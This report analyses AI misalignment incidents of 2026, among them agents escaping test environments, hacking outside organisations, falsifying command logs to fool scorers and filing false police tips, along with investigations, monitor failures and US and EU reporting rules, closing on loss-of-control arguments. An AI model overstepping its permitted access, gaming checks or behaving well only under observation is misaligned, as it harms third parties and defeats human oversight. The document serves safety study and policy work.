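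Because of that decision, OpenAI may have missed a useful warning. The wiki posts were a precursor of the Hugging Face breach, because agents in separate runs were communicating through a site they could all edit and sharing ways to get online. The posts stopped 19 days before the attack began. If OpenAI had treated them as a security incident, the staff who saw the alert on 27 June might have taken it more seriously. If it had also published what it knew, Anthropic might have started its own search a month earlier.

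The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an AI research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on a US Department of Education website, apparently by agents linked to OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed misalignment incidents months after the incidents happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

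| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Delay before discovery | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude broke into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to three months | 30 July |
| Claude broke into another outside system | January 2026 | Anthropic | About seven months | 9 September |
| Claude attacked a software project in a UK test | July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Five weeks at most | 4 August |
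| OpenAI agents posted on a German wiki | From 24 May 2026 | A wiki moderator, then outside researchers | One to four weeks | 4 September |
| Claude submitted visa forms | May and August | Anthropic | Four or 13 months for the oldest | 9 October |
| Claude sent a false police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 October |

The delay for the visa forms is uncertain because accounts date them differently. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while Hoefer gives the months without a year.

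### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic reasoned that Claude arguably had good grounds for treating real systems as part of the exercise, because it had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped on its own once it recognised that its target was real.

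By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment as well as the open internet connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

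Several experiments supported the new explanation. During the incident with the software library, Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent of the responses probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1 percent of its actions. The comparison is imperfect, because the original model often did not address whether the systems were real, but it shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it had no task to finish.

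Researchers also ran replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22 percent of replays.

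The encouraging sign from July, that the research model stopped, was largely luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the original run made it look more reliable at stopping than it was.

A company that had read only the July report might have checked its network connections and made no changes to its models. The check would have been worthwhile, since Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four of its break-ins. But checking connections would not have prevented the UK incident, in which the model had internet access by design.

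The July report also suggested that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have helped. Later experiments cast some doubt on this. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of these limits immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model was already pursuing its plan when it received the reminders, so the experiments do not show how well clear instructions would work from the start. They do suggest that a model can stop following an instruction during a long run.

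Anthropic had good reasons to report quickly. It told the affected organisations about the break-ins three days after finding them, and its public report encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. Those benefits depended on knowing what had happened, which Anthropic could establish much faster than why it had happened. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was also partly wrong about why the agents acted as they did. A fast report can be useful without explaining a model's behaviour, and any explanation it offers should be clearly labelled as provisional. Anthropic said that its July report reflected its understanding at the time, but it took 41 days to publish the correction.

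### Rebuilding the incidents as tests

Anthropic then built evaluations that recreated parts of its own incidents and those of other organisations. In a rebuilt capture-the-flag exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted area. The model could complete another set of tasks, mostly ordinary programming work, only by probing or breaking out of its isolated environment. A simplified version of the Hugging Face attack tested a model's willingness to take each step rather than its skill. An AI system simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk.

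In the capture-the-flag exercise, Anthropic counted the share of 150 runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into somebody else's system:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the isolated environment | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
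| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models, behaved far better than Mythos 5 in the first two tests. But in the capture-the-flag exercise, their rates were higher than those of the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only slightly lower than Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so comparing the newest models only with it exaggerates the progress. The improvement is clearer in the attempts to leave the isolated environment.

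The ranking is also doubtful. Opus 4.7 scored 22 percent in the exercise, yet it was the model that attacked a real company in four runs. Anthropic warned against using the results to rank its models precisely. The AI system that ran the tests tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often a model would meet such conditions in ordinary use.

A more basic difficulty is that the models correctly described the setting as simulated. In 76 percent of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated everything as a simulation. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people and organisations it met as bots or actors. The newer models caused severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

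If the simulation was unconvincing, the newer models may have sensibly concluded that it wasn't real, and would behave better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion on the real internet, where it was false. The UK institute's results suggest the opposite, that newer models may behave better when they suspect a test. The rate of roughly 30 percent could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to real behaviour.

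Anthropic attributes the fall in biased reasoning from about 80 to about 30 percent to unrelated changes in training, so the fall does not measure what the company learned from the incidents. It had not been closely tracking this behaviour before it investigated them.

### Looking for a cause

Anthropic found no single root cause. It found milder forms of biased reasoning in about 2 to 4 percent of training episodes, such as a model deciding that a shortcut was acceptable because the automatic checks would not detect it. The rate did not rise during training, so the training did not seem to reward the habit.

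Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out a few training exercises that taught the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It had trained one version with the exercises and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more useful. Anthropic released it, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

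The simulated Hugging Face attack suggests that rewards for cheating during training may be another influence. None of Anthropic's ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments where it could earn rewards by cheating did so in 38 percent of runs. Anthropic used another company's incident to test a possible cause, and the result supports OpenAI's finding that its models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions.

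### Tests that cover the last incident

Anthropic now includes the rebuilt scenarios in its standard testing before release. It wrote that this testing now covers the incidents "but it did not anticipate them". The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and also had no permitted solution, and it expects that other gaps remain.

Earlier system cards had described precursors. In a business test, one model reasoned its way into price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical. Another searched a computer for users' credentials. Anthropic knew about both tendencies but had not discovered how far a model would take them when it worked for many hours on an impossible task.

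A rebuilt test can show whether a known failure has returned, just as a special connector protects a patient from a known injection error. To find new failures, testers have to identify what the old ones had in common and vary it. Many of these incidents began when a model could not finish its task in the intended way. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the target computer shut down after 24 hours, and in another, the model accidentally made its target unreachable. In another incident, a practice visa form failed to load. Many of the OpenAI agents that discussed their tasks before the Hugging Face breach had also been given tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

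This suggests a simple remedy, giving the model a way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task as soon as it realised the target was unreachable, and seven more times later, but a software fault prevented it. Anthropic tested the remedy by replaying the research model's run with a command that let it quit without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When Anthropic started the replay at a later point, after the model had begun to wonder whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time, so the option may work best early on.

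Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable, to check before each evaluation that it is isolated from the internet, and to state limits as instructions rather than descriptions. If someone has left a connection open, the description "You do not have internet access" is false, but the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A new monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment reliably caught this behaviour. An existing monitor, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in stored transcripts, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But it flagged the research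 model's behaviour only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. OpenAI made reading models' reasoning a central part of its response to the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's results suggest that a monitor should also judge actions separately from the reasoning.

### New policies on what to publish

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour and a policy for future disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. One report described a model that used other people's access keys without permission while looking up earnings figures, then invented the figures when it could not find them. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

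Under the policy, any employee can flag a possible case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little more investigation within 12. It set no deadline for complex cases. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), these include many of the most serious cases and would have included the Hugging Face breach.

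The policy addresses the main failure in the wiki episode, because a case no longer has to look like a security breach for OpenAI to report it. However, OpenAI still decides what to publish, and a publication deadline cannot shorten the time it takes to notice an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". A faster disclosure process could have shortened only the last nine days. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

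In September, Anthropic promised its own regular reporting process, with criteria for what it would report and when. One result was its October report, which left out the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These omissions protect the organisations but give other developers less to learn from. OpenAI cautioned that its reports describe individual cases and do not show how often misalignment occurs. Readers can therefore use them to decide what to test for, but not to judge whether misalignment is becoming less common.

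METR's inquiry at Anthropic could answer some of the remaining questions. METR has wider access there than the investigators had at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, so METR can examine how the company works as well as what its models did. The first agreement, announced on 9 September, was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered the company's use of AI to speed up its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the incident inquiry. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry by early December.

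## Reporting rules in the United States and the European Union

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves when to disclose the incidents of 2026 and how much to reveal. Laws in California and the European Union (EU) already require some incident reports, and New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027. Yet, as GovAI points out, the public learned of these incidents from companies, outside researchers and government testers rather than from the official reporting systems.

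### Who must report, to whom and how fast

California's law, SB 53, applies to frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines them as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

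- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

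A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

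Only deception of the developer can be reportable before anyone is harmed. Lawmakers had considered a broader duty, but they limited the reporting of hacking to cases involving physical harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own definition of an incident, but the final version adopts California's, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's.

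The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, policing or medical devices, must report to national authorities.

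| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | State government | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU, advanced general-purpose models | The model's provider | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| EU, Article 73 | The high-risk system's provider | National authorities | 2 days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Probably not until December 2027 |

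The uncertainty about Article 73 comes from an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It did not postpone Article 73, but it did postpone the test for which systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 probably covers no systems until that test applies. National authorities were due to receive their enforcement powers in August 2026 anyway, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

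The amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. But the Commission could fine companies for breaking them only from 2 August 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to do so.

### The federal government's steps in October 2026

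The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to report such incidents. On 4 October President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's new name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. After Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real visa applications, the task force announced that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement did not explain how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report.

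According to Hoefer, the task force then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a reporting process. Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The task force has 120 days from its creation, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations.

On 16 October, the federal standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test advanced agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become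 one.

This definition depends on whether an agent crossed a limit, not on whether anybody was harmed. It also extends beyond computer security. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of the agencies' examples, including agents that contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. But an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it, so an agent following instructions that a criminal hid on a web page does not count primarily as a control incident.

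### Would the Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

The breach apparently did not have to be reported in California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only reporting criterion the breach could have met was deception of the developer.

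That category is harder to rule out. OpenAI's agents got past the controls on their internet access, and some falsified records of their commands to fool an automatic scorer. The exemption for tests may not apply, because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill rather than to provoke deception of OpenAI. However, it is debatable whether this falsification subverted OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The behaviour would also have to show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, and the developer judges this first, since it decides whether to file a report.

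New York would probably reach the same result, because it uses the same definition.

European Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

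The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. Stolen credentials and copied code do not obviously qualify. It is also unclear whether the Act covers tests that take place before a model's release, a question Stegmüller raises in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating both companies and lawyers disagreed about how far its authority reached.

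The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the agents that posted on a German wiki, but would not say when. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) carried the confirmation three days after outside researchers published their findings. The Commission said OpenAI had been in contact about another incident, involving the code library RubyGems, but had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

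Under the federal guidance, the breach is a control incident because the agents left a closed test and attacked another company. Several of the earlier warnings would also count. In May, agents were already reaching the internet without permission, and in early July they took control of an internal service. These events harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so a rule based on harm would not have covered them, even though reporting them could have helped to prevent the breach. OpenAI would have been asked to report them under the guidance, but the guidance is voluntary and came out three months after the breach.

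### What happens after a report

A report can prevent later harm only if somebody uses it, and the rules differ greatly in what they require next:

| Rule | Investigation | Correcting the cause | Sharing with other developers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | State office must review each developer's report | Not required | Not required | Yearly summary, from 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office may investigate | Company must describe its corrective measures | Not required | Not required |
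| EU, Article 73 | Provider must investigate | Provider must take corrective action | Not required | Not required |
| Federal guidance | Company should find the root cause | Company should strengthen controls before restarting | Indirectly, through voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA | As early as feasible, where appropriate |

New York has created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce its law.

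California's system is built mainly to warn the government. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its purpose is to ensure that severe or high-risk events are tracked and addressed in time. The state's form must cover the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons it qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not have to cover why the incident happened. Officials may pass the reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them through records requests. Before passing reports on, officials may remove information that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

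The yearly summary will be anonymous and combine all the incidents the state has reviewed. This approach works for airline pilots, who file thousands of reports on similar problems. Other developers will learn much less from the summary if there are only two or three incidents, because the useful details may be the ones that identify the company.

Nobody outside the government can yet tell how well the system works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A large developer that fails to report can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

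The EU system for general-purpose models is closer to accountability. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the AI Office's new powers with those of a competition regulator. The office can inspect companies, demand information, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties. A binding commitment could require one company to correct a fault, but GovAI notes that the EU does not require independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

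Only the federal guidance is designed mainly for learning. It recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot alter, look for root causes, and check their monitoring and shutdown systems before they restart. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that it also recommends working with outside auditors. NIST is well suited to receive candid reports because, like NASA in aviation, it does not punish those who file them. But Clayton has said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", and a company may reasonably wonder whether what it tells NIST will reach the task force.

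None of these rules does much about slow detection. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, so if the tip had been reportable, a report 87 days after the event would still have been on time.

People affected by an incident can also wait a long time to hear about it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the federal guidance for addressing laboratories and neglecting the organisations their agents attack. The article, written by an executive at a security company, counts roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia about one of them. Victims need a prompt warning more than a complete explanation, because an organisation that does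 not know about a break-in cannot replace its stolen passwords.

### Why liability makes companies write less

Companies fear that candid reports will be used as evidence against them. McGregor attributes the problem to tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm, because a claimant has to show that harm occurred.

Recent lawsuits have made the danger more concrete. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and plaintiffs in about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. OpenAI faces a growing number of claims that its products are defective. McGregor concludes that the companies best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them.

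California's law reduces this problem only slightly. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but does not bar courts, prosecutors or regulators from using them. The attorney general can pass the reports to other officials and is the only person who can sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep a report as short as the law allows.

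A safe harbour could encourage companies to put more in their reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary system and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.

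One objection to shielding companies from liability for incidents they report is that a company could ignore repeated warnings from its staff, report the resulting break-in, and leave the victim to pay for the damage. Protection that broad would also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.

Aviation avoids much of this problem because its immunity excludes accidents and deliberate violations. The immunity also protects individuals, most of whom have little to gain from an honest mistake. An AI company may save time and money by skipping a precaution, so giving it the same immunity would be harder to justify.

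In a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without anyone filing a report, whereas an AI regulator would depend on what companies volunteered. He also thought lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which AI agents had escaped.

A narrower safe harbour would answer most of these objections. The law could stop claimants from using the report itself but let them use the underlying logs, transcripts and emails. Victims could still prove negligence, but a company would not weaken its position by writing a frank analysis. The protection could be limited to near misses and promptly reported incidents, and withdrawn from companies that hide evidence or fail to correct the fault. Some lawyers would still worry that a frank report would show claimants which emails to ask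 for, so companies would probably be less candid than under full immunity. Accepting this seems reasonable if it preserves victims' right to compensation.

### Proposals for better rules

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
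4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Require companies to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Together, these measures address most of the points where learning failed in 2026. Hugging Face detected its attackers without knowing whose agents they were; with better attribution, the warning would have reached OpenAI sooner. The independent investigators at OpenAI could not examine the company's decisions, but a legal requirement could give them that authority. A duty to report near misses might have led staff to pass on what they saw in May, but only if they had recognised its importance.

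The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, wants a narrower duty. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends mandatory reporting only for precisely defined incidents, and voluntary sharing for near misses and other early signs. The Forum argues that broad definitions would hide serious cases among trivial ones, and that companies would share fewer concerns if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report them. It also wants deadlines that leave time for analysis, because early reports may give the wrong cause.

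The members have an interest in avoiding stricter rules, but these problems are real. Hospitals collected millions of reports that nobody had time to analyse, and Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents was partly wrong. A regulator could reduce both problems by asking for a brief notice within days and a full analysis later, and by employing enough people to sort the reports. The US nuclear regulator already screens out most of the reports it receives and studies the rest.

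There is less evidence for the Forum's confidence in voluntary sharing. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including models' ability to act autonomously. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements but describes none. OpenAI knew by late May 2026 that its agents were reaching the internet without permission. Anthropic, another member, began to search its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. Either OpenAI had not shared what it knew, or the information had not prompted Anthropic to search.

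Another industry proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), comes from a working group under the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Companies would share reports, mainly about security, without every report leading to a lawsuit or an enforcement action, and governments would only be observers. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, supports the idea in the CircleID article but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the reports. He proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons so that developers outside the network can also benefit.

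In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, proposes giving the government a much larger role. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a detailed argument for why it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. A government agency would investigate and could require every relevant developer to make the necessary changes.

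Under this system, a company that claims its agents cannot reach the internet without permission would have to report the first agent that does. The report would be required even if the agent did no damage, because the company's claim would have been disproved. Other companies would then have to correct the same weakness. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would need to be extended to tests and internal use to cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach. The agency would also need to diagnose failures correctly, since a mistaken order would make the whole industry adopt the wrong fix.

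H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as hazard, failure and security incident, start with voluntary measures and create a path towards federal reporting, according to McGregor. Common definitions would make reports easier to compare but would not by themselves require anyone to file one. NIST is also examining what AI incident reports should contain as it updates its general advice on computer security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

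### Should the rules cover more than frontier models?

California and New York decide which developers to regulate partly by how much computing power was used to train their models. This keeps the burden off small companies, but a less powerful model can still do harm if somebody gives it tools and freedom to act. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

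They also argue that reporting should not be left to the original developer alone. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the company may never hear about a failure. Businesses that build or use products based on the model are more likely to notice. Extending the duty to all of them would produce many more reports, including several about the same event, so it would make sense to start with agents that can spend money, change important records or control equipment.

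Some failures may not be attributable to any one developer. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes each incident. Their examples include pricing software at German petrol stations, where competing programs reacted to one another and raised prices without anyone arranging it. Each company might check its own program and find nothing wrong.

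Customers or researchers who can compare several companies may be the first to notice such a pattern, but the draft guidelines gave them no clear way to report it. California accepts reports from the public, but its Office of Emergency Services is required to review only those from developers.

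## Loss of control of an advanced AI: a catastrophe with no earlier case to learn from

Reporting rules work only if people can investigate an incident afterwards and change what they do. People might not have that chance if they lose control of an AI system, meaning that they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, because the harm could be so great that nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

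The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, because these happened many times and left survivors. An existential catastrophe would leave no opportunity to learn from the error, so Bostrom calls this reactive approach "unworkable". People would have to foresee the danger and pay for precautions before any such catastrophe had happened.

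Bostrom's earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but the physicists could not safely find out by trying, so they had to rely on calculation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies similar reasoning to AI alignment in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. He argues that developers can survive the failures of weak systems and learn from them, but that at some point they will run a system capable of killing everyone, and alignment has to work on that "first critical try". Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that most of the danger comes from having neither.

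This argument applies only to harm that people cannot recover from. If an AI system disabled the internet for a month, the damage would be terrible, but people would still be around to learn from it.

### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means learning from harm how to recover in better shape. He thought resilience was usually better.

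Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, explain that anticipating a danger requires knowing what will happen, when, and how to prevent it without making things worse. They think this is often impossible. Unnecessary precautions can also shorten lives, because they use up money and richer people tend to live longer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from the workplace.

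But a society can recover from a mistake only if it survives, and Wildavsky accepted that it should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had already said that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky and Bostrom therefore disagree less about the principle than about how well people can foresee such dangers. Bostrom's argument shows that waiting for the harm would fail, but anticipation could fail too.

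Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that alignment has to work the first time it really matters, but he thinks people can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky also grants that weaker systems provide information, so the two disagree about how much of it will still apply to stronger ones.

Christiano is less hopeful that companies will use what they learn. He thinks they can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He also thinks there may never be a "fire alarm" that convinces everyone of the danger.

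### When smaller incidents help

Smaller incidents can help prevent a catastrophe under four conditions:

- Precursors occur before the catastrophe.
- Somebody notices them.
- They share causes with the catastrophe.
- They come early enough for people to act.

Some possible precursors of a loss of control have already occurred. In 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments, worked together without permission and falsified records of their commands. But Yudkowsky argues that the worst problems may first appear in systems that are already dangerous. Developers cannot observe what a model would do with an opportunity to overpower them until it has one, or believes it has one.

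Christiano replies that developers train models continuously as their abilities grow, and reward them for impressive results. A model that could build a devastating technology would therefore follow slightly less capable ones. This makes warnings more likely but does not guarantee them, because a gradual increase in ability can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. A model might cooperate only until it could rebel successfully.

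Precursors to loss of control have been hard to notice even when models made little effort to hide them. Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models. Precursors are even harder to notice in models that recognise tests, because these models may behave well only when they think someone is checking. The UK AI Security Institute's results raised this concern about newer Claude models.

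Yudkowsky worries most about a model that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this deception appears at a typical point among alignment problems, about half of the others will first appear after it, when models may already be hiding things. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they solve it, they can go on to study the other problems, and if they fail, the deception alone may be fatal. That is a good reason to work on deception first, but only if researchers can tell whether they have solved it.

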